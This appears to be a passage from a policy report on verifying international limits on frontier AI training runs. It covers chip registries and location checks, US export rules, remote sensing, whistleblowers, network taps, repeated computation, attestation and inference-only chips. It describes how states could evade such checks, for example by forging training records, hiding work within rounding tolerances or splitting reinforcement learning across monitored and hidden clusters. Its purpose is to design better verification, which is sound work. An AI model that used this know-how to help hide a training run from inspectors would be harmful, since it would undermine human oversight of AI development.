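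| Size of secret run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| **10^25** | 2,900 | 800 |
| **10^26** | 29,000 | 7,900 |

To rule out a 100-day run of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03 per cent of the 10 million chips. Clerical errors alone could produce a larger gap, so inspectors would also need to look at how the missing chips are distributed. A hundred thousand chips missing in small numbers from thousands of owners would probably reflect bad bookkeeping, but inspectors would need an explanation if all of them were missing from one country.

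If American prosecutors are right, large numbers of chips already leave the recorded supply chain. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An indictment from November 2025 described routes through Thailand and Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

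### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Between visits, a chip could report its own whereabouts. A server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back, so:

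greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away, so it could be in Malaysia or on Sumatra but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. Detours and busy equipment slow real networks down, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. A cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond, because radio signals travel through air faster than light travels through glass. Replies to several servers narrow the area, but the method distinguishes distant countries better than neighbouring buildings.

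A delay can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but not nearer, so a fast reply shows that the chip is close, while a slow reply does not show that it has moved. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in the method being imprecise, because a state could show which region its chips are in without revealing the address of a data centre. That could matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to join, given the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites.

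The main weakness is the private key. Anyone who extracted it could answer location checks from an approved site while the chip worked elsewhere, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering. A state with its own chip industry might be able to extract a key even if a smuggler could not. Even a reliable location check does not show what the chip is computing.

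The American chip industry has opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass and the association wants to avoid its costs, so neither is neutral. A public trial on a few thousand exported chips would be better evidence than either statement.

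### What American export rules would record

The Chip Security Act is a bill that aims to stop advanced chips from reaching China illegally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). An August 2025 version would have required every exported chip to permit location verification (House Rules Committee, 2025). The June 2026 text, which Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), is looser. It would let the Commerce Department accept signal checks, periodic audits, or a trusted company's signed statement that it still has all its chips. It would not oblige the department to require hardware changes or a switch that disables chips remotely.

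The Act was not yet law in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, quotes unnamed sources who said that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Act to the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, and its final text was not public. The Act's chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

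Huizenga's text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chip. This record would give an international body an excellent starting point for tracking exported American chips. But the text exempts chips inside the United States, which has more large AI data centres than any other country. China would have no reason to accept a registry that left out those chips, so the US government would have to extend a system it designed for foreign buyers to American companies.

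The inspections could also be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that audits are only one permitted option, and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the bill's wording supports the criticism. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expects the committee's version to require ten extra officials and $12 million by 2031. That would be enough staff to process licences and reports, but too few to count many chips.

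A second set of American rules is already in force. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department released an interim rule on 16 November restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and that it took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 chips. The score is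 the same for 8-bit operations, because the chip performs twice as many a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take slightly more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The rule counts data centres together if they share resources or workloads, and suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but recipients with American headquarters are exempt and must instead report monthly. Operators that already exceed the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, and officials will judge applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’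 2.0* (2026). An earlier rule, from January, covers chips sold to China itself. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it requires importers to vet their customers, and exporters to identify certain remote users if the importers rent out the computing.

An international body could use the information collected under these rules to learn who rents large amounts of American computing abroad, which it could not learn from a list of serial numbers. But the November rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, although the same chips may be able to train other models. The information also belongs to the US government, which collects it to keep computing away from China, whose cooperation the agreement needs. Chinese officials would want to check the American figures against their own before relying on them.

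### Satellites, heat and electricity

A government can search for hidden sites without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, and Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so infrared images may reveal a data centre in an ordinary-looking building.

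At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts and 100,000 draw 140 megawatts. The largest AI sites are much bigger. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is planned for about 1.2 gigawatts, more than eight times the 140 megawatts. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would use about as much power as a steelworks with a large electric furnace, so analysts would have to distinguish it from ordinary heavy industry. A site of 10,000 chips would be even harder to pick out. National electricity statistics would not help much, since 140 megawatts is roughly one part in 8,000 of the average output of China's power stations, which is more than 1,000 gigawatts.

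Electricity records are more useful for a single site. If a data centre has declared 50,000 chips but draws 140 megawatts, twice what those chips need, inspectors have good reason to visit. They cannot convert power into operations without knowing the type of chip, because a newer model may do twice as much work with the same energy. Wasil and colleagues accept that such measurements may detect only large violations. They also list ways to evade them, including underground buildings, cooling with large bodies of water, and sites inside power stations.

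*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods. Wasil and colleagues give no detection rate for satellites or for any other method on their list. Researchers could measure the rate for satellites by asking analysts to pick out data centres from images of a country's industrial sites, then checking their picks against a list of known data centres. False alarms would matter as well as misses, because if analysts wrongly picked 5 per cent of 2,000 similar-looking sites, inspectors would have to visit 100 sites that were not data centres.

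### Informants, interviews and intelligence

A hidden data centre needs engineers, electricians, guards and suppliers, and any of them may report it. Governments already pay informants who report financial misconduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their evidence. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million after three informants exposed the misuse of customers' money. The informants received $83 million.

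The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who provide evidence of chip smuggling the same percentages of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also forbid employers to retaliate and require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House had not yet voted on it. These protections would help an employee of an American exporter, but an engineer on a secret project in China would risk prison and could not rely on an American court. An international scheme would at least have to offer that engineer safe passage and a new home.

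Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If *n* people know and each has an independent probability *q* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if only 20 people know, or if all 200 know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting. A state can therefore greatly reduce this chance by keeping its project small or frightening its staff. In practice the individual chances are not independent, since one arrest may silence everyone else.

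Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government may stop employees from contacting inspectors. Inspectors could question staff separately about which machines they use and compare the answers with the site's records. Similar interviews have not always worked. Before the 2003 war, many Iraqi scientists refused to meet UN inspectors unless a witness or a tape recorder was present. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left, but interviews under those conditions did little to prove it. An honest state would therefore have its own reason to let inspectors choose whom to interview and speak to them alone.

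Intelligence agencies can add human sources, intercepted messages and computer espionage, and they need no agreement to do so. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier. But American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find it hard to verify evidence from intelligence agencies. A government may also withhold its best evidence from an international body to protect the source.

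### The 2024 inventory and what has changed

Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten verification methods. A government can use five of them on its own, three need the inspected state to admit inspectors, and two need special features in the chips. The table gives the broad classes of evasion they identified and adds later developments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports two of these developments, Malaysia's plan for its data centres and the new duties of foreign chip factories.

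| Method | Broad class of evasion | Developments since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and other remote sensing** | Concealed buildings and cooling | Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement |
| **Whistleblowers** | Secrecy, small teams | US Senate passed rewards for reporting chip smuggling |
| **Energy monitoring** | Disguised power use | Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their power use |
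| **Customs data** | Domestic or older chips | Malaysia's plan also covers chip imports; US rule adds monthly reports |
| **Financial intelligence** | Shell companies | US rule may affect those who finance data centres abroad |
| **Data-centre inspections** | Hidden hardware, false logs | Audits are an option in the Chip Security Act |
| **Chip-factory inspections** | Hidden production | US rule makes foreign factories check who owns their customers |
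| **Developer inspections** | Hidden code, unregistered developers | Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside companies |
| **Chip location tracking** | Altered chips, false locations | Signal checks are an option in the Chip Security Act |
| **Chip-based reporting** | Altered software, divided training | Baker and colleagues still list unsolved security problems |

Most of the practical progress has come from export controls, which have given national officials new powers to trace chips and customers but have not given any international inspector access to a data centre or factory.

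### The hardest cases

Governments and companies already own millions of chips, and nobody entered them in a shared registry when they left the factory. An agreement would have to begin with a declaration of existing stocks, which inspectors could compare with factory output, customs records and invoices. If owners had a period to report forgotten or smuggled chips without penalty, some would probably do so. Chips that stayed hidden would remain a problem even as some failed, because better training methods would let the others do more. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and 10 per cent of them fail each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, the remaining 81,000 chips could do what would have taken about 730,000 at the start.

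Small sites that work together are harder to find than a single large site. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would each draw 7 megawatts, and together they could perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, even if slower connections between them halved the chips' utilisation. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors may have to cover even fairly small data centres. The American rule already applies at 750 chips and adds linked sites together, but it relies on suppliers to learn about the links. A treaty with the same limit would bring many ordinary businesses under inspection, and it might still miss a network whose owners appeared to be unrelated.

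American export records do not include chips made in Chinese factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate the most a factory can produce from its floor area or its lithography machines, but this limit would be loose because it doesn't show how many chips work. Suppose a plant processes 2,000 silicon wafers a month, with room for 60 AI chips on each, or 1.44 million chips a year before rejects. If 40 per cent of them work, the plant produces 576,000 usable chips, and if 50 per cent work, it produces 720,000. That difference of 144,000 chips is larger than the missing stock in the first example. Inspectors would therefore have to count finished chips inside the plant, and China would want the same access to the factories that supply American companies. Tighter export controls might make this access more important, since they give China another reason to make its own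 chips.

A state outside the agreement could refuse inspectors. Members would then depend on satellites, customs records, intelligence and any conditions they had attached to chips sold there. The November rule, for example, applies to American chips in data centres even in countries that never agreed to it. The United States has also threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. But if China sold its own chips to non-members without similar conditions, buyers could avoid the American conditions, so a system that covered other countries would need the United States and China to impose the same terms.

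## Checking what a declared data centre computed

Suppose a state declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations on ten thousand H100s. The same chips could perform four times as many operations in 104 days, so inspectors can't rule out a much larger run by counting chips alone. Nor can they rely on the state's own log files, because its staff can edit them. Inspectors need records that nobody can change afterwards, and a way to test them without taking away the model's parameters, the training data or customers' conversations.

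Baker and colleagues ask separately whether a known data centre's declared models and outputs came from the claimed computation, and whether its declarations account for everything it did. The second question matters because a record of what 8,000 chips did could be accurate even if another 2,000 in the same building were training something else.

### From record to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes in detail how such a check might work between two hostile governments. It is a working draft, and nobody has yet built or tested the whole system. Its example is one customer's request to a finished model, but similar steps could apply to a training run, which moves far more data. One such run is the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model that ten thousand H100s train in 104 days.

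Data travel between the machines as pulses of light in glass fibre. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, diverts a copy of the light to a monitoring device called a network tap. The tap cuts the stream into blocks and calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of each one, without interpreting the data. With a common method, the fingerprint is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, however large the block is. Changing a single bit of the block produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another block with the same one. The full training state of the example model, meaning its parameters and the running averages used to adjust them, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, but its fingerprint is still only 32 bytes.

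The verifying party receives only the fingerprints, which serve as cryptographic commitments. It also supplies the tap, so the inspected state has reason to fear that the device will leak secrets. A splitter on the outgoing line gives the state the same stream that the verifying party gets. The state calculates the fingerprints from its own copy of the data and confirms that the stream contains nothing else. The state's equipment also receives and re-sends the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or shape of the light pulses. A second splitter lets the tap confirm that the state passed the fingerprints on unaltered.

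The state keeps the data itself and an index of what each block contains, such as a batch of training text or the training state after step 400,000. If the laboratory saved the training state every hour, by the end of the run it would have about 2,500 copies, totalling 14 petabytes.

Later, the verifying party picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed facility inside the data centre. The state has to supply the matching data. The facility holds at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each party and one by a third country or organisation, and each repeats the recorded computation. Fast AI chips are too complex for anyone to vouch for completely, so in each system a small, simple computer supervises them. It gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the result the state claimed, so that a corrupted chip can't just copy that result.

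If the three systems agree, they release an answer in a form the parties chose in advance. For a training run, it could be a yes or no on whether the recorded steps produced the recorded model. The state fails the check outright if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the fingerprint. A different result from the repeated computation is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the three systems disagree with one another, no answer leaves the facility, and the parties have to investigate. A device could fail deliberately so that the missing answer passes one bit of information to its owner. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many such failures they will tolerate.

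Repeating an hour of the example run takes 10,000 chip-hours, so a sealed facility with 100 H100s would need four days. If each training step processes 16 million tokens, the run has about 940,000 steps of just under ten seconds each. The same facility could repeat one step in about 16 minutes, but inspectors would need the training state from just before and just after it. Saving the state at every step would take more than five million terabytes. The laboratory could instead fingerprint every step, keep only hourly copies, and regenerate the missing states when inspectors asked for them. A hundred such requests would occupy the whole cluster for about 50 hours, or 2 per cent of the run's length. This works only if repeating a computation gives exactly the same numbers as the original, which it often doesn't.

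### Why repeated computations differ

A chip rounds the result of each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers, and the order may depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip processes together. In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow.

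Checking a training run is also difficult because developers usually give a new model random parameters, and two honest runs with different random starts end with different, equally valid models. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore tests whether a training record looks like the product of genuine training. The developer publishes the data set, the model's structure and the training procedure beforehand. A verifier also trains a model with them and measures how much of the change between steps is consistent signal and how much is noise. The developer's record has to meet a cutoff that depends on the verifier's own result. A separate program checks for unusual patterns, and the method limits how many steps may repeat steps from the previous pass through the data.

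Under the example agreement, the laboratory would commit to its starting parameters and the order of its data, so inspectors could avoid the problem of random starts. They would then rerun short segments of the training and allow for differences caused by rounding. To set the tolerance, engineers could run genuine segments many times on different machines and measure how much the results differ.

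Suppose that honest repeats differ by 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the differences follow a bell curve. A limit of 13 would wrongly reject about one honest segment in 740. If a cheat's alterations raised the average difference to 12, the same limit would catch only 16 per cent of the altered segments. Lowering the limit to 12 would catch half of them but also reject one honest segment in 44. Inspectors who checked a few hundred segments would then have false alarms in almost every run. A commenter on Cankaya's draft warned that a cheat could stay within this noise until inspectors learned to ignore it.

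Cankaya would prefer to require an exact match rather than allow a tolerance. The laboratory would record the type of chip, the exact parameters, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Another machine could then reproduce the original order of addition. When a model is answering requests, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is small. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition in software for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, but only for running the model, not training it. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another prototype that overcomes these differences at a workshop in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

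Commenters on the draft disputed how much of a data centre's work can be repeated exactly. One objected that every program and library in the data centre has to behave identically, and that a single update could break this. Cankaya replied that the common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them, which Cankaya also considers a separate problem. Some evidence suggests that training can be made repeatable with little loss of speed. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines use repeatable software in their own training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the loss at 5 per cent. However, both companies chose to do this for their own reasons and wrote their software accordingly. A treaty would have to require it of every laboratory above the threshold, including those whose programs depend on closed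 code from suppliers.

### Forged training records

The idea of checking training by repeating parts of it predates the debate about treaties. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning". As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, the developer saves the parameters at intervals and lists the data used between saves, and a verifier replays some of the segments. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the approach to agreements between states. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the parameters they held. Inspectors would collect logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training transcript that explained them. The same year, Choi and colleagues proposed ways to test whether a transcript lists the data actually used to train a model, partly by checking how strongly the model has memorised that data.

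Other researchers soon found ways to fool the early schemes. If a convincing false record takes less computation to produce than the claimed work, a state could use the difference for a secret run while its transcript described a harmless one. Tolerances made forgery easier, because a forger could move the parameters towards a chosen result in steps that each fell within the permitted error.

Newer designs close some of these loopholes. If taps fix the fingerprints during the run, the state can't invent a more convincing history later, and if the repetition must match exactly, a forger can't hide changes within a margin of error. But a state could still prepare the deception before the run, with code or data designed to pass a partial check. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the unsolved research problems. A successful repetition is therefore good evidence about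 the steps that were repeated, but weaker evidence that the whole run was what it seemed.

### Chips, cables and power meters

Records can come from the chips, the cables between them or instruments that measure the building. In a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues treat these as three technical layers and argue that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

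The chip itself is the best source of evidence about what it computed. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which encrypts data during processing and can produce an attestation, a signed record of the software the chip loaded. When the system starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with its private key. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and learns which program the chip loaded, without seeing the data. With further development, chips might also keep logs of their activity for confidential analysis.

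All of this depends on the manufacturer and on whoever manages its keys. China would have to trust an American company's signatures, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Each would also have to believe that the chips' owner couldn't extract a key and sign false statements. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current confidential computing gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and is generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose parameters fill several terabytes of memory. States might have to replace many existing chips. They would also need to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious function by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

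Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to develop general-purpose chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build trusted electronics for inspections and, according to Cankaya, have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. This is a strong argument against relying on attestation alone, though attestation may still be useful between allies or as one of several sources of evidence.

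Taps capture the data that pass between machines, and states could add them to existing data centres. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt has used 60 similar devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap in which several processors check each fingerprint of the data, so that no single processor needs to be trusted by all parties. The design provides raw evidence of what known clusters did, but does not address whether that work was permitted or whether the state has other clusters.

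Network taps are harder to use on training than on a finished model serving users. A finished model can run on a group of a few hundred chips, and inspectors need to watch only the modest flow of requests and answers at the group's edge. A training run connects thousands of chips through a much faster internal network. Inspectors could watch only the cluster's outer connections, but they would see little of the traffic inside. Otherwise they would have to tap the internal network, perhaps at randomly chosen links. The engineering firm Amodo is testing whether simple splitters can work on these links, which carry 53 to 112 billion light signals a second. Baker and colleagues also consider it an open problem to show from such traffic that a cluster did only the claimed work. The strongest versions of the taps would require new hardware next to the chips.

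Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use, so they don't rely on accurate reports from the chips. They also reveal little about a model, which makes them easier for a government to accept. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports early work by Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp on recognising broad types of work from a chip's power use. In another demonstration, Hausenloy and Li used a version of the AI model Claude to distinguish training a model from running one, based on records of power, temperature, memory and chip activity.

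The accuracy of the power meter determines how few undeclared chips inspectors can detect. At the example site, which draws 14 megawatts, a 2 per cent error equals the power used by 200 chips. In 104 days, 200 H100s could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations, well below the European threshold of 10^25. A meter that accurate could therefore rule out a large second run on undeclared chips.

It would not detect a second run on the same chips. Suppose the laboratory reports a utilisation of 30 per cent when its chips reach 40. The site performs 3.6 × 10^25 operations, but the declared run accounts for only 2.7 × 10^25. The other 9 × 10^24 operations are almost enough for a run at the European threshold, and the electricity bill would be much the same. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work on similar chips to see how long it should take, but a laboratory could write its declared program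 to run slowly, so Baker and colleagues want better estimates of the highest utilisation that a program can reach. The sensors also need secure enclosures, and the analysis needs a separate group of chips that the verifying party can trust.

No layer is ready to be used alone against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until there is substantial progress on the problems they list. Combining layers would help most where they fail for different reasons. A stolen signing key, for instance, would not change a power meter's readings, and a tap could distinguish programs that the meter can't.

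### Where to open the records

A person or a machine eventually has to examine the laboratory's real data. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues look for a way for a state to prove that all its computations followed the rules without revealing anything else. They call this "verifiable confidential computing" and describe two ways to come close to it.

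One approach relies on the confidential computing features of existing chips, which would issue commitments to the data and code they use. The other relies on new network devices, with enclosures around the hardware so that no traffic can bypass the devices. In both approaches, the state then sends encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which checks the data against the commitments and runs tests that both sides have agreed on. Only the results leave the neutral data centre. The parties build, maintain and guard it together, and neither can see the data inside. They also inspect the hardware at both sites and monitor it continuously.

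The two approaches have different timetables. Confidential computing could cover part of the world's AI chips fairly soon, but any new feature inside chips would take several years to design, manufacture and install. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months of focused work, but they expect the whole system to take a few years of serious effort. They acknowledge many open questions about how costly and difficult the network devices would be. They think it appears possible to run both approaches in parallel, which would give states two independent checks that rest on different sources of trust. A flaw in a chip maker's keys, for example, would not necessarily affect the network equipment.

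Cankaya prefers a sealed facility inside each inspected data centre, so that secret data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A shared neutral centre would be easier to guard than dozens of small facilities, but it would concentrate the secrets of several countries in one place. The data would also have to be transported there safely, and the host country might close or seize the centre in a crisis. For a first agreement that covers only a handful of very large sites, on-site facilities seem easier to negotiate, since each government would keep physical control of its own data. That advantage would shrink as the agreement extended to smaller sites.

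Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make both kinds of facility unnecessary. These mathematical proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A laboratory could prove that it knows a set of parameters with a given fingerprint, and that these parameters turn a certain input into a certain output, without disclosing them. The verifier would need no access to the data and no trusted chip in the laboratory's building.

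The obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself needs about 5 × 10^13 operations, which the chip could do in less than half a second, so the proof took roughly 1,900 times as long. This may be tolerable for finished models, because the verifier needs proofs for only a small random sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day.

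Training would be harder to prove. One step of the 400-billion-parameter run takes about 27 chip-hours. If proving it also took 1,900 times as long as the step itself, a facility with 100 chips would need three weeks to prove one step. Researchers at the May workshop discussed proofs of the total computation used in training, but *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training mainly as a direction for future research. Existing proof systems also work with whole numbers, and nobody has shown that they can reproduce the exact rounding of a large AI chip with a practical amount of computation. Repeating the work in a sealed facility is therefore the more realistic choice for a training-run agreement in the next few years.

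### Telling training from use

A state may also declare that a data centre only runs finished models (inference) and doesn't train any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) notes that most chips used to run models can also train them, so other states would want proof. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, has a draft treaty on its website. *Article VII* of the treaty would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, and would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

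Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an internationally monitored slowdown, relies on the same difference. During training, racks of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas when answering customers they send and receive mostly text. Plan A would physically remove the fast network between the racks and leave a slower one for requests and answers. The slower network would also need a speed limit, since ordinary data-centre networks are very fast.

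A bandwidth limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack should be enough for text. At that rate, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, which is a terabyte at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours to send, while normal training needs a new update every few seconds.

However, developers have found ways to train with much less communication. About 20 groups of chips each trained a separate copy of a model called Covenant-72B, and they combined their changes only once every 30 steps, after compressing them 146-fold. For a model with a trillion parameters at four bytes each, a compressed update would be 27 gigabytes and would take 46 minutes to send at the limit. If 30 steps take five minutes, training would be about ten times slower than normal, which would be a serious handicap but wouldn't make training impossible. The method may improve, but it may also work less well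 for the largest models, because Covenant-72B had only 72 billion parameters and a frontier data centre would need thousands of copies.

Inspectors could make this harder by wiping the memory of each rack at intervals and reloading only approved models, so that a rack that was secretly training would lose its progress. To prove that nothing else remains in memory, the inspectors fill it with random numbers and then ask for a few of them at unpredictable moments. If the rack had kept anything else, it would have no room for all the numbers. Amodo's first test reportedly took about a day for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Wiping solid-state drives took most of that time. Cankaya expects wiping the working memory alone to take tens of minutes, so a data centre could keep its drives outside the monitored racks and wipe them much less often.

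Plan A also uses taps and repeated computation. The main dispute is about who should control the computers that repeat the work. If the verifying party controls them, it can read the program and look for signs of training, but it might also learn trade secrets and customers' conversations, and a clever programmer could still disguise a training program. If the inspected state controls them, its secrets are safer, but the verifying party can see only outside features, such as how much data went in and out.

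Those outside features may be enough. Given a fixed copy of the model and its software, inspectors can reproduce a long answer from about two megabytes of text. To reproduce a single training step, they would also need the current training state, which for a trillion-parameter model is 10 to 20 terabytes, several million times as much. A rule could therefore require every output to be reproducible from the approved model and a small amount of new data. A cheat might try to divide the training into smaller pieces, but would have to reduce the data needed for each piece by a very large factor. The idea still needs to be tested by people trying to defeat it.

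Reinforcement learning exposes a weakness in all these checks. In the earlier example, generating attempts took more than three times as much computation as learning from them. A state could generate the attempts at a monitored data centre, where they would look like ordinary use, and do the learning on a much smaller hidden cluster. It would then have to load the improved model back into the monitored racks. A list of approved models or a strict limit on incoming data would block that step, but either would also hinder a company that updates its models often for legitimate reasons. Even a well-monitored inference site could therefore contribute to a forbidden run, so inspectors would have to ask where its output went.

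### Chips that cannot train efficiently

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed using hardware limits to pause the training of frontier models for about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and would instead make chips that are efficient only at running them. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, call this a "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. States could keep the economic benefits of existing models while they phased out the older chips.

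Holliday told the science magazine Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations needed for training and could also refuse to run unapproved models. The most restrictive kind has the parameters of one approved model built into its wiring. Taalas, which already makes such chips, claims that it can adapt them to a new model by changing only two of about a hundred metal layers, and that it can deliver about two months after receiving the parameters. These chips are a risky purchase today because models are replaced so quickly, but a pause would remove much of that risk.

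A chip with fixed parameters can't be used to change them, so its limits are easy to understand. Chips that accept different models are harder to judge, because training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a user might find slow ways to train with the operations that remain. The plan only needs to make training on these chips too slow to produce a frontier model. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Secretly training a much more capable model would take an even larger effort, which leaves the designers some room for error.

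For the first few years, the hardwired pause would depend on the checks it is meant to replace. Companies would keep using the training-capable chips they already own until enough new ones arrived. Inspectors would have to register the old chips and confirm that they were only running models, not training them. Fithian acknowledged to Nautilus that the tools for this are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. States would also have to inspect chip factories, confirm that the new chips match their approved designs, and monitor the old ones until their owners retired or destroyed them. The researchers would allow some training to continue in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where inspectors would still face the problem of checking declared runs.

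The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want a pause if each can confirm that the other is complying. The example agreement is less demanding because it sets no ceiling on training runs, but inference-only chips could still help. A company that used them to serve its customers could show inspectors the hardware and would have to open far fewer records. Inspectors could then concentrate the sealed facilities, taps and repeated computations on the smaller number of sites that can train a frontier model.

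## How much certainty is enough and what inspection gives away

Network taps, power meters and repeated computations all leave some chance that a secret training run goes unnoticed. Governments can accept that chance if cheating still isn't worth the risk, which depends on the quality of the instruments and on what a state would gain by cheating and lose if caught. They also have to consider what information the inspected state reveals in each inspection.

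### When cheating stops paying

Let *G* be what a state gains from a secret run that nobody discovers, *L* what it loses if inspectors catch it, and *d* the chance that they do. The state can then expect to gain:

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*

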